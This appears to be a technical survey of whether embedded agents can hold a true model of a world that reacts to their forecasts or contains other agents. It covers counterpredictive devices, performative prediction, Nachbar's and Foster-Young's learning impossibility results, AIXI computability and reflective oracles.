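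A sequence can defeat a predictor without being designed to. Laplace's rule, for example, fails on a clock that alternates between tick and tock. Simple patterns like this are easy to add to the hypothesis class. If an agent's class includes all programs up to a certain length and running time, the computable sequences outside it need longer or slower programs. Our world might produce one of these just because it is complicated, or because it contains a device that computes the agent's forecasts and acts against them.

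Our world might also not be computable. Schervish remarked that, as far as he knew, nature is not bound by the limits on what statisticians can compute. In that case, even a class containing every computable hypothesis could leave out the true environment.

The weather doesn't react to forecasts the way outcomes do in Oakes's example. Dawid cites a 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, which found that experienced weather forecasters were on the whole well calibrated. This shows that a forecaster who would fail in some possible world can still do well in the actual one. It isn't evidence that the forecasters' hypotheses about the weather were exactly true, since a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is also calibrated.

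## Do real worlds contain things that defy an agent's predictions?

Forecasts don't change the weather, but the road builders in Demski and Garrabrant's example read the map and build elsewhere. Demski and Garrabrant compare the mapmaker's position to the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is not true", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. A mapmaker can draw an accurate map of a world that doesn't change, but this map is part of the world it describes, so changing the map also changes the world.

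The builders look at the map and build something different from what it shows, just as each term of Putnam's sequence differs from what a predictor predicts. Putnam only had to show that such a sequence is possible, but the builders have to obtain the map and react to it in time. Philosophers have debated since the 1950s whether real people and machines could contradict any predictor in this way.

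### Scriven's contrary chooser

Izolda Takács traces the debate to a 1950 article in which Karl Popper used Kurt Gödel's work in logic to argue that no physical predictor can predict itself. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, shifted the focus from the predictor to the person whose choice is being predicted.

One of his examples is an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The refusal tells the driver that the agent expects another accident, so the driver may take more care and prove the agent wrong. Scriven argues that a well-informed person could defeat even a secret prediction, by working out what it must be. He assumes that:

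1. A rational chooser has at least two options.
2. She cares more about proving the prediction wrong than about which option she ends up with.
3. She knows all the information the predictor uses, and can work out what it implies about her choice before she has to choose.

Suppose the information is correct and implies that she will turn left. She and the predictor both conclude this, and she turns right, so the information was not correct. The information must therefore either contain an error or imply nothing about which way she will turn. If it implies nothing, the predictor has no prediction to keep secret.

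Scriven uses an experiment to argue that a person can always do the opposite of what an omniscient psychologist would predict. One person guesses aloud whether another will turn his head left or right, and the other turns it the opposite way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching the omniscient prediction, so after ten rounds the chance that none of them matched is less than one in a thousand.

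Scriven adds that a computer could play the chooser's part, because the contrary motive is easy to program. He doesn't think this refutes determinism, because something still causes the choice and we may be able to explain it afterwards.

### Can both sides finish their calculations?

Lewis and Richardson (1966) point out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that it does not help the predictor to work out its prediction and then reverse it, as many people suggest. The chooser duplicates the predictor's final prediction, however many times the predictor reverses itself.

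Their own objection concerns the amount of calculation. The predictor's failure shows that the choice is unpredictable in principle only if the predictor had enough computing power to finish, and the chooser can defeat the prediction only if she also finishes. Scriven assumes that both can finish, but the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does.

Suppose, for example, that the predictor needs 100 steps more than the chooser in order to simulate her, and she needs 100 steps more than the predictor in order to duplicate its calculation. If the predictor has $P$ steps and the chooser has $C$, both can finish only if

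$$P \ge C + 100 \quad \text{and} \quad C \ge P + 100$$

No finite numbers satisfy both conditions. If the chooser has 1,000 steps and the predictor has 1,100, the predictor finishes and the chooser runs out of steps, so the prediction comes true. If the chooser has 1,200 steps instead, the predictor runs out of steps and has to guess.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be a chooser who defeats it. But Scriven's argument requires one chooser who could defeat every predictor, and they see no reason to believe that there could be one. Putnam's proof likewise doesn't show that any single sequence defeats every predictor.

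The argument still fails if the chooser may take unlimited time, because the predictor may too. If either finished, the other could finish later, so both would have finished. If they cannot both finish, both must calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson deny that anyone could do this even in principle.

Whether an embedded agent can predict a contrary machine therefore depends on which of them has more computing power. The agent may be able to predict weaker machines, but its world may also contain stronger ones.

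### A box with two lights

A machine needs almost no computing power to defy a prediction if it receives that prediction first. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box flashes green when it receives the prediction "red" and flashes red when it receives "green". More time or computing power doesn't help a predictor that must reveal its prediction to the box.

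This seems to conflict with Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the positions of all things could calculate the entire future. If the universe is deterministic, such an intellect should be able to predict what the box will do, but the box should be able to falsify that prediction.

Ismael's solution has two parts. First, no intellect inside the universe could have the information it needs. In Newton's physics, a complete list of the past events the intellect has observed settles what comes next only if nothing else could interfere, and no part of the universe can check this. In special relativity, an event one second from now may depend on something 300,000 kilometres away, from which no signal has yet arrived.

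Second, the prediction helps cause what the box does. To predict the light, the predictor has to predict its own prediction, but doing so gives it a reason to change that prediction. Ismael notes that such effects hardly matter for predicting the tides in New Zealand, but they are very disruptive when people know what others expect of them.

But a prior can include a true hypothesis about the box, namely "the light will be the opposite of what I announce". A very short program can compute this. AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as input, so AIXI could treat the announcement as an action and soon learn how the box works. It would then know what the light will do after either announcement, and that either announcement will be false. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) recommends resolving similar dilemmas with conditional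 forecasts, such as a forecast of global temperatures for each of several levels of air pollution.

The problem is worse for the agent if the box has access to its private probabilities. Suppose a wire carries $p$, the agent's probability that the next flash will be red. The box flashes red if $p$ is below one half and green otherwise, responding to the forecast like the weather in Dawid's reply to Oakes. No value of $p$ is correct, and the agent's log loss is at least one bit on every flash. If the agent is computable and its hypotheses must give definite probabilities based only on its past percepts and actions, its prior leaves out the true environment.

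### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves limits on any device inside a universe, whatever the laws of physics and however powerful the device. Let $u$ be a complete history of the universe. A device consists of two functions of $u$. Its setup $X(u)$ determines which question it tries to answer, and its answer $Y(u)$ is 1 for yes or −1 for no. Both depend on $u$ because the device is part of the universe. What the device is asked about, such as the colour of a light at noon, is also a function of $u$, written $\Gamma(u)$.

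The device infers $\Gamma$ if, for every value $K$ that $\Gamma$ can take, it has a setup $x$ such that in every possible history with $X(u) = x$,

$$Y(u) = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \Gamma(u) = K$$

To infer the colour of the light, for example, the device needs one setup that always gives the right answer to "Is it red?" and another that does the same for "Is it green?"

No device can infer every function of its universe, because none can infer its own answer. To do so, a device would need a setup in which it correctly answers the question "Is your answer no?" But if it answers yes, the correct answer is no, and vice versa.

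Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot infer each other's answers if their setups are independent, meaning that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Suppose they could:

1. The first device has a setup that correctly answers "Is the second device's answer no?" In this setup, $Y_1 = -Y_2$.
2. The second device has a setup that correctly answers "Is the first device's answer yes?" In this setup, $Y_2 = Y_1$.
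3. Because the setups are independent, some possible history contains both. In that history $Y_1 = -Y_1$, which is impossible for a number that is either 1 or −1.

One device may still infer the other's answer. If the two setups could never occur together, step 3 would fail.

Wolpert's definition allows the answer to arrive after the event, but it requires the device to be right in every possible history with the relevant setup. By this definition, a forecaster who would be wrong in even one of those histories does not infer the weather. A Bayesian learner with a realizable prior usually doesn't meet the requirement either, because it may start by assigning the truth a low probability. The theorems therefore rule out a device that is infallible about everything, including itself, but they don't rule out a realizable prior.

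They also don't show that there is anything no device can infer. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, a later paper on the same framework, proves that if the possible histories can be listed one by one, then for every function with at least three values there is a device that infers it.

### Forecasts that come true

People can react to a forecast without making it false. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because published forecasts change what people do. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954 that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction, and Herbert Simon made the same argument about elections that year.

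Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the proof. Let $R(p)$ be the share of the vote that a candidate gets if the published forecast is $p$. The forecast comes true if

$$R(p) = p$$

A value of $p$ with this property is called a fixed point. Both the forecast and the result lie between 0 and 1, so $R(p) - p$ is at least zero when $p = 0$ and at most zero when $p = 1$. If $R$ is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some $p$ from 0 to 1.

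Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters sympathize with the underdog, so she loses a quarter of a point for every point by which the forecast puts her above 50%. In percentages,

$$R(p) = 60 - \frac{p - 50}{4}$$

If the pollster publishes the original 60%, the candidate gets 57.5%. Publishing 57.5% instead gives her about 58.1%. But a forecast of 58% comes true, because publishing it lowers her share from 60% to 58%. If voters instead preferred to back the winner, and she gained half a point for every point the forecast put her above 50%, the correct forecast would be 70%.

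Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that to find this number in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, the forecaster must know the whole function $R$, including how far people believe the forecast. A correct forecast may therefore exist without anyone finding it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

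There may also be several correct forecasts. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will see the answer. An answer of 10% would make them lose interest, an answer of 90% would make them invest heavily, and either answer would then be correct. Even if the system knows exactly how everyone will react, that knowledge doesn't determine which answer it should give, and its choice affects the founder's future. Heitzig proposes that it report a set of probabilities instead. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on all or part of it, and the system reports the smallest such set.

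### When the response jumps

Scriven objected that voters' reactions may not be continuous. Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote without a forecast, but enough supporters would desert her to lower her share by ten points if a forecast showed her winning. She would then get 45% after any forecast above 50% and 55% after any other forecast, so no forecast of her share could come true. If she lost only three points, a forecast of 52% would be correct. Scriven thought such a jump plausible because the predicted winner changes at 50%.

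Election results can only change in jumps, because votes come in whole numbers. Suppose 579 voters are sure to support a candidate, 420 are sure to oppose her, and one contrary voter supports her unless the forecast is exactly 580 votes. A forecast of 580 produces 579 votes, and any other forecast produces 580. No forecast is exactly right, but 579 and 580 are each wrong by only one vote. In general, some forecast has an error no larger than the largest jump. This guarantee is of little use to an agent facing the box with two lights, where the probability of red jumps all the way from 1 to 0.

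A real box might measure the agent's probability $p$ slightly inaccurately. When $p$ was close to one half, the box would sometimes register a value just below one half and sometimes just above. The chance of a red flash would then fall smoothly from 1 to 0 as $p$ increased. If errors in both directions were equally likely, a forecast of 50% would be exactly right, though no more useful than a guess. A computer that ran an exact digital copy of the agent's program would not make these errors.

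Randomizing can restore calibration here, as it did for Foster and Vohra's forecaster. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an example in which an event has probability $p + 0.01$ if the forecast $p$ is at most one half, and $p - 0.01$ if $p$ is higher, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster who chooses at random between 0.5 and a slightly higher number is right on average, but has a mean squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example.

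Always forecasting 0 would reduce the error to 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time. So a forecaster rewarded for accuracy may prefer a forecast that is not a fixed point. According to a comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, this is because changing a forecast can improve its score by making the outcome easier to predict, as well as by making the forecast more accurate.

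### What it takes to defeat an agent

A world that defeats an agent in this way must meet three conditions. First, something in it must have access to the agent's forecasts, or to the agent's program and the data the program uses. If the agent can treat its public announcements as actions, access to them is not enough to make the prior misspecified. If the agent randomizes, access to its program reveals only the probability of each possible forecast, not which one it will draw.

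Second, whatever has this access must be able to respond in time. A box that receives the forecast over a wire needs only a step or two. A machine that must run the agent's program needs slightly more computing steps than the agent uses, and must finish them before the agent's next percept.

Third, the response must jump past every forecast that would otherwise have come true. Large groups of people often don't respond this abruptly. For example, when an app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and make its traffic heavier. But different drivers switch at different levels of predicted traffic, so their combined response is fairly gradual, and some forecast is likely to be nearly correct.

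No law of physics prevents a world from meeting all three conditions. To build a device that defeats a computable agent's forecasts, a person needs only a copy of the agent's program and data, a somewhat faster computer and a lamp that the agent can see. Such a device would make the agent's prior misspecified even if everything else in its world were simple. An agent that never encounters one does not have this problem, though its prior may leave out the true world for other reasons.

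## Can two agents each hold a true model of the other?

A device that does the opposite of what an agent forecasts must either receive the forecasts or have more computing power than the agent. Two agents that only want to predict each other can fail to model each other correctly even if neither has such an advantage.

### Simulations that never finish

Kosoy's Alice and Bob, two programs that simulate each other forever, could be players in a game who each run the other's program to find a best reply. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that this method works if the other program finishes. But if both players use it, each needs more steps than the other, like the predictor and the chooser in Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven, so neither finishes. A faster computer doesn't help, because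 it doesn't change the number of steps needed.

This shows only that two programs cannot both predict by running each other in full. If Alice always plays heads and Bob always plays tails, each can store an exact model of the other in one line. Or suppose Bob simulates Alice for 1,000 steps and plays heads if he has no answer by then. If Alice has a few thousand steps, she can simulate him and have an exact model of him, but Bob reaches his limit before he can predict her.

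### Omega and Bob

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb argues that Omega and Bob cannot have perfect models of each other. If they did, Bob's model of Omega would contain a perfect model of Bob, which irreflexivity rules out. Gelb does not mention running time in this argument.

The argument assumes that a perfect model of Omega reproduces its internal workings as well as its behaviour. Suppose Omega puts $100 in a box if it predicts that Bob will open the box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Bob can hypothesise that the box contains $100 if and only if he opens it. This hypothesis describes Omega's behaviour exactly, and it contains no model of Bob because it takes his action as an input.

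The argument also assumes that Bob cannot contain a perfect model of himself. A program can contain its own complete description, as a quine does, so Bob may be able to store both Omega's program and his own. But he cannot finish running this model before he acts, because it runs Omega, which runs Bob. The argument therefore depends on the same regress as the two simulations.

A realizable prior only has to include a true hypothesis about how the other agent behaves, which is a much weaker condition than having a perfect model. Game theorists have studied whether two players can both meet this condition.

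### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

In a repeated game, the same players play one game over and over, and each sees every past move. A strategy is what this report has called a policy. The players are in a Nash equilibrium if none of them could gain by changing strategy while the others kept theirs.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, asked what happens when players start with their own beliefs about each other and update them by Bayes' rule. Their theorem assumes that:

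- The game repeats forever.
- Each player knows her own payoffs, and chooses a strategy that maximizes her expected payoff given her beliefs. Later payoffs count for less than earlier ones.
- Each player's beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually chose. Any event that has positive probability under those strategies must also have positive probability under her beliefs.

The last condition holds if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that she gives the others' actual strategies a positive probability. Even a probability of one in a billion makes her beliefs compatible with the truth.

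Under these assumptions, the Blackwell-Dubins theorem implies that the players' forecasts of future play converge to the truth. Because each player chooses a best reply to nearly correct forecasts, their play also comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, or at least an approximate one, in which nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. Players may remain wrong about how the others would respond to moves that nobody makes. But as Nachbar explains in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996), Kalai and Lehrer show that some equilibrium with nearly the same path of play exists anyway.

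The theorem does not explain how players would come to have compatible beliefs. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) prove the convergence in another way, and argue that the role of compatible beliefs in it casts doubt on the theorem's relevance.

### A class that contains its own best replies

For both players to have a grain of truth, each one's best reply must be among the strategies that the other considers possible. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies that meets this condition in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

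Every strategy in the class cooperates until some round $t$, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One member of the class never defects first. A player who believes her opponent is using one of these strategies knows that any defection will end cooperation for good, so she only has to decide when to defect first. For example, if she is reasonably patient and certain that her opponent will defect in round 10, she does best to defect in round 9. Her best reply is in the class whatever probabilities she starts with. If both players reason this way, they either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

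Leike and colleagues note that the class loses this property if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who fears an early defection may then do best with a strategy outside the enlarged class, in which she defects first and then cooperates once to find out whether her opponent is playing tit-for-tat and will forgive her.

### Matching pennies

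Nachbar's main example is matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the other player if the choices are the same, and loses a point if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, both players choose by tossing a fair coin every round.

Suppose each player thinks the other is using one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin. With these beliefs, she can learn to predict any of the three. If she starts out thinking they are equally likely and sees five heads in a row, her probability for "always heads" rises to 32/33.

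But none of the three strategies is a best reply to such beliefs, because none of them uses what the player learns. The matcher would do better to choose anything in the first round and then copy her opponent's first move in every later round. She loses nothing by this if her opponent is tossing a coin. Similarly, the other player can play the opposite of the matcher's first move in every later round. The table shows what happens if both play this way.

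| First round: matcher, opponent | Every later round | Winner of every later round |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | heads, tails | opponent |
| heads, tails | tails, tails | matcher |
| tails, heads | heads, heads | matcher |
| tails, tails | tails, heads | opponent |

In the first row, the matcher sees heads and then tails, so she concludes her opponent is tossing a fair coin. She keeps forecasting heads at 50% while he plays tails forever, and she loses every round. Her opponent correctly forecasts that she will play heads, but he is wrong about her strategy, because she would have played tails forever if he had started with tails.

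### Nachbar's theorem

We could add the two copying strategies to the class, but a best reply to the larger class would have to be more complicated still. Nachbar (1997), the published version of the paper, concludes that in many repeated games, players with suitably diverse beliefs will each choose a strategy that the other was certain would not occur.

Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves a more general version. For each player, take the set of strategies that the other considers possible. In the games that the theorem covers, these sets cannot meet all three of the following conditions:

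- **Learnability:** if both players use strategies from the sets, each learns to forecast the other's next move accurately, except perhaps in a vanishing share of rounds.
- **Consistency:** each player's own set contains a best reply to her beliefs, or strategies as close to a best reply as we like.
- **Diversity:** if a player's set contains a strategy, the other's set contains versions that do the same calculation but relabel the resulting moves. If it contains a strategy that randomizes, it also contains a similar one that does not.

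Sets of strategies defined by a limit on complexity usually meet the diversity condition. Two examples are the set of all strategies that remember only the last ten rounds and the set of all strategies that a computer program can carry out.

The proof constructs what Nachbar calls an "evil twin" for each non-random strategy. In matching pennies, the matcher's evil twin predicts her next move and plays the opposite, so she loses a point in every round. If she learned to predict the twin, she would expect these losses and could do better by tossing a coin, which would average zero points per round. Her strategy is therefore not a best reply to any beliefs that would let her learn to predict its twin.

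Diversity implies that the twin of every non-random strategy in the matcher's set is in her opponent's set, and learnability implies that she would learn to predict each twin. So none of the non-random strategies in her set is a best reply. Randomizing doesn't help, because a random strategy can be a best reply only if the non-random strategies it mixes are best replies too.

In a game where both players win by choosing differently and lose by choosing the same, a program's evil twin is an exact copy of the program. The twin is closely related to Putnam's sequence, which is built by running a predictor and choosing the opposite of each prediction.

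The theorem holds for players with any degree of patience if a player can guarantee more by randomizing than with any single fixed move. Matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games meet this condition. For sufficiently impatient players, it is enough that neither has a move that is best whatever the other does. Giving one player a larger set of strategies does not always restore consistency. Nachbar notes that consistency still fails if one player's set contains all strategies that a machine with fixed, finite memory can carry out and the other's contains all computable ones.

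### Unrealistic and inconsistent assumptions

Adding the true hypothesis about the weather to a learner's prior doesn't change the weather, so realizability may be unrealistic in this case, but it isn't contradictory. In a game, adding a true hypothesis about the opponent can change a player's best reply, which may make the opponent's hypotheses about that player false. Correcting the opponent's prior may then change the opponent's reply. This is why Demski and Garrabrant say that realizability can be inconsistent in games. For example, Nachbar's theorem shows that, in the games it covers, no priors let both players optimize, learn and keep an open mind about a diverse set of strategies that includes the ones they use.

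The contradiction goes away if we drop diversity. In matching pennies, if each player is certain that the other is tossing a fair coin, both can toss fair coins and be right. But if one of them gives any probability to "always heads", and none to "always tails", tossing a coin is no longer a best reply for her. So the players would have to be in equilibrium before they had learned anything about each other.

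The prisoner's dilemma class leaves more room for learning, since a player can be unsure when her opponent will defect. But it excludes strategies that forgive, alternate or return to cooperation in any other way. Wyeth and colleagues point out that it also works only for one game whose rules the players already know.

A broad class of strategies can have a grain of truth if the best move does not depend on the opponent. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who care only about the current round do best to defect whatever the other does. Their priors could include every computable strategy and still be realizable, because both players would always defect, and "always defect" is a computable strategy.

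Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's learning requirement is too strong. For play to converge to equilibrium, players only have to learn to predict optimal play, not every strategy in the set. Norman shows that this weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. A player whose beliefs meet the weaker requirement may still fail to predict an opponent who does not play optimally.

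### Uncertain payoffs

Nachbar's theorem places conditions on what the players' beliefs include. Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that prediction can fail whatever the players believe and however they learn.

The theorem starts with a two-player game, such as matching pennies, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players randomize over all their moves in every equilibrium. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small random amount drawn from a continuous interval. Each player knows the distribution of these amounts but sees only her own payoffs. The players then repeat the game forever, maximize their expected payoffs exactly, and learn about each other only from past moves. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and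 play never comes close to equilibrium.

The reasoning is simplest for players who care only about the current round:

1. If both players are certain to make particular moves and both predict this, one of them is about to lose and would rather switch. So if both predict well, at least one of them must be randomizing.
2. A rational player randomizes only if her options are exactly equally good. Suppose the matcher gets 1.02 points for matching on heads, gets 1 for matching on tails, and loses 1 for any mismatch. She is indifferent only if she forecasts heads at exactly 100/201, or about 49.75%.
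3. Her forecast can depend only on past moves and what she believed at the start. There are only finitely many possible histories at each round, so she has only finitely many possible forecasts. The chance that a payoff drawn from a continuous range makes one of them exactly right for indifference is zero.

The proof is much longer for patient players, because they could also use threats and promises. Foster and Young show that such players could predict well only if they randomized for many rounds in a row, which also has probability zero.

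By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, players whose priors contained a grain of truth would learn to predict each other. In these games they almost certainly fail to, so at least one player's prior leaves out the other's actual strategy. Foster and Young extend the result to any finite game if the random amounts added to the payoffs are normally distributed, because large amounts can turn any such game into one that contains something like matching pennies. The failure then occurs with positive probability rather than almost certainly.

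The result depends on exact optimization. In the example above, a matcher who tosses a fair coin against another fair coin gets 0.005 points less per round than if she always played heads. Two players who didn't mind losses this small could both toss coins and predict each other correctly, provided they expected this from the start.

### A known opponent with no computable best reply

Even a player who knows her opponent's program may be unable to compute a best reply to it. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that when players care about their long-run average payoff, some computable strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma have a best reply but no computable one. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved the same for a large class of repeated games in which later payoffs count for less,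 including the prisoner's dilemma.

The constructions use a question that no program can always answer correctly. Every program is given a number and run with that number as its input. Group A contains the numbers of the programs that stop and output 0, and group B contains the numbers of those that stop and output anything else. Suppose program number $m$ always stopped, and output 1 for every number in A and 0 for every number in B. If it outputs 0 when run on $m$, then $m$ is in A and it should have output 1. If it outputs anything else, then $m$ is in B and it should have output 0. So no such program exists.

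A strategy can turn this question into a test. In outline, the opponent must use her moves in certain rounds to say which group each number belongs to. The strategy runs the numbered programs for longer and longer, and punishes her if one stops with a result that proves her wrong. This strategy is computable because it doesn't require the answers in advance. A perfect reply exists, because every number in A or B has a right answer and any answer will do for the others. But every computable reply eventually gets an answer wrong and is punished.

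Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, found exactly which two-player games allow this when players care about their long-run average payoff. They are the games in which the most a player can earn in a round depends on her opponent's move, so the opponent can punish her by choosing a move that lets her earn less. Matching pennies does not qualify, because a player can run her opponent's program to predict each move and always win the point.

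Dargaj and Simonsen also report a result by Lance Fortnow and Duke Whang, who found a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma that runs in polynomial time but has no computable reply that is close to optimal in the long run. A player can therefore have an exact model of this opponent, predict its next move after any history, and still be unable to compute a near-optimal reply. A class that contains every computable strategy and a best reply to each must also contain uncomputable strategies, as does the class that Wyeth and colleagues construct using reflective oracles.

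## Can a hypothesis class contain the agent that learns it?

AIXI's hypothesis class contains every computable environment and some uncomputable ones, but none that contains another AIXI. Adding hypotheses that are harder to compute does not fix this if it also makes the agent harder to compute, because the agent then falls outside the larger class too. In 2015, researchers constructed a class that avoids this problem. It includes every computable environment, as well as environments containing agents that use the class as their prior.

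### How far AIXI is from its own class

A program can approximate the probabilities in AIXI's environments from below, but AIXI's own forecasts, like those of the Solomonoff prior, are only limit-computable. Choosing an action is harder still, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI is not even limit-computable. One difficulty is that actions can tie. If going left is worth 0.6 and going right 0.5, a program's estimates of these values will eventually rank left higher and keep it there. But if both are worth exactly 0.6, the ranking may keep changing, so a program that follows it may never settle on an action.

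The same paper describes a limit-computable version of AIXI that accepts any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. The margin lets the program keep its current choice until another looks better by, say, 0.01. Once the estimates are accurate enough, every switch brings a real improvement, so the program must eventually stop switching.

### Joint AIXI

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter study "joint AIXI", an agent that, unlike AIXI, uses the Solomonoff prior to predict its own actions as well as its percepts. It predicts the next percept by conditioning on all its past actions and percepts, including the action it has just taken.

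A hypothesis now gains weight whenever it predicts the agent's own actions well. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weights and the agent goes left. If one gave this action a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the agent will favour the first by nine to one. It will also rely more on that hypothesis to predict percepts, although it has not yet seen how the world responds.

The agent's actions come from a process outside the class, so nothing guarantees that joint AIXI will learn to predict them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. In their simple test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as a reward. A person would notice this rule within a few rounds, but for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of it. Its probability for the correct reward drops below some fixed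 number less than 1 infinitely many times. The proof relies on a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. Kusum explains that the adversary in that theorem uses the Solomonoff prior's predictions to choose the bits that the rule leaves free.

The missing probability goes to programs that never print another bit. For instance, the prior might give 0.60 to the right bit, 0.01 to the wrong one, and the remaining 0.39 to the possibility that no bit appears. Dividing each of the first two numbers by their sum raises the right bit's probability to about 98%. Wyeth and Hutter show that, with this correction, joint AIXI learns to predict every deterministic environment, whatever the adversary does. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but nobody has settled the question.

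They also leave open what happens when joint AIXI chooses its own actions. It might never produce the sequence that defeats it.

### Reflective oracles

Giving an agent more computing power does not let it predict other agents with the same power. A machine with a halting oracle could predict any ordinary program. But Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that it could not, in general, predict other machines with the same oracle. To address this, they propose an oracle that sometimes answers at random.

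The oracle serves machines that can toss coins and consult it. Every question has the form "Is the probability that machine $M$ outputs 1 greater than $p$?", where $p$ is a fraction such as 1/2 and $M$ may itself consult the oracle. The oracle is reflective if its answers obey these rules:

- If the probability is greater than $p$, the answer is always yes.
- If the probability is less than $p$, the answer is always no.
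- If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer yes, no, or at random with any odds.

Suppose $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.7. Another machine can find this probability without running $M$ by repeatedly halving the range. It asks whether the probability is greater than 0.5 (yes), then 0.75 (no), then 0.625 (yes), and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to a range about a thousandth wide. Two machines can therefore predict each other without getting stuck in an infinite loop as Alice and Bob do.

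The oracle also handles machines that may run forever. If $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never stops, the oracle answers as if the probability of a 1 were some number from 0.5 to 0.7. In effect, it divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, so that every machine's output probabilities add up to one.

### A program that reverses the answer

Kleene's theorem allows us to write a program $R$ that has access to its own source code. $R$ queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

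Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. $R$ then outputs 1 with probability $1 - q$. The table covers several values of $q$.

| $q$ | Probability that $R$ outputs 1 | Answer that the rules require | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always no | no |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | always no | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | any | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | always yes | no |
| 0 | 1 | always yes | no |

Only $q = 0.5$ works. The oracle has to answer this question by tossing a fair coin, so $R$ outputs 0 and 1 equally often. $R$ still outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, but this causes no contradiction, because the oracle may give either answer when the probability is exactly 1/2.

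A program that obeys the oracle, outputting 1 for yes and 0 for no, is consistent with $q = 0$, $q = 0.5$ and $q = 1$. There are therefore many reflective oracles, and they do not all give the same answers.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

A reflective oracle has to answer infinitely many questions about machines that depend on one another's behaviour. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists, by an argument similar to the one for forecasts that come true:

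1. Make two infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. One contains a guess at the probability of a yes to each question. The other contains a guess at the probability that each machine outputs 1.
2. Use the guesses about machines to find which probabilities of a yes the rules allow. This is 1, 0 or, where the guess exactly equals $p$, anything from 0 to 1.
3. Work out a new probability for each machine from the first step it takes. If it tosses a fair coin, for example, average the guesses for the two states it might enter. If it consults the oracle, weight them by the guessed probabilities of yes and no.
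4. If the original lists are among the allowed results, they describe a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such lists exist.

The theorem requires that the allowed values leave no gaps. For $R$'s question, the rules require $q$ to be 0 if $R$'s probability of outputting 1 is below one half, and 1 if it is above. Plotted against that probability, this rule is a step, and $R$'s behaviour is a line sloping down from $q = 1$ to $q = 0$. If the oracle could not randomize, the line would pass through the gap in the step. Randomizing fills the gap with a vertical segment, which the line crosses at $q = 0.5$.

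### An agent inside its own class

Leike and colleagues fix one reflective oracle and define their class as every environment that a machine with this oracle can generate. A program can list all these machines because the oracle fills in the probabilities of those that run forever. This avoids the usual obstacle to building such a class, which is that no program can list all the programs that always finish. A machine with the oracle can then compute a predictor that dominates the class, and this predictor is itself a member.

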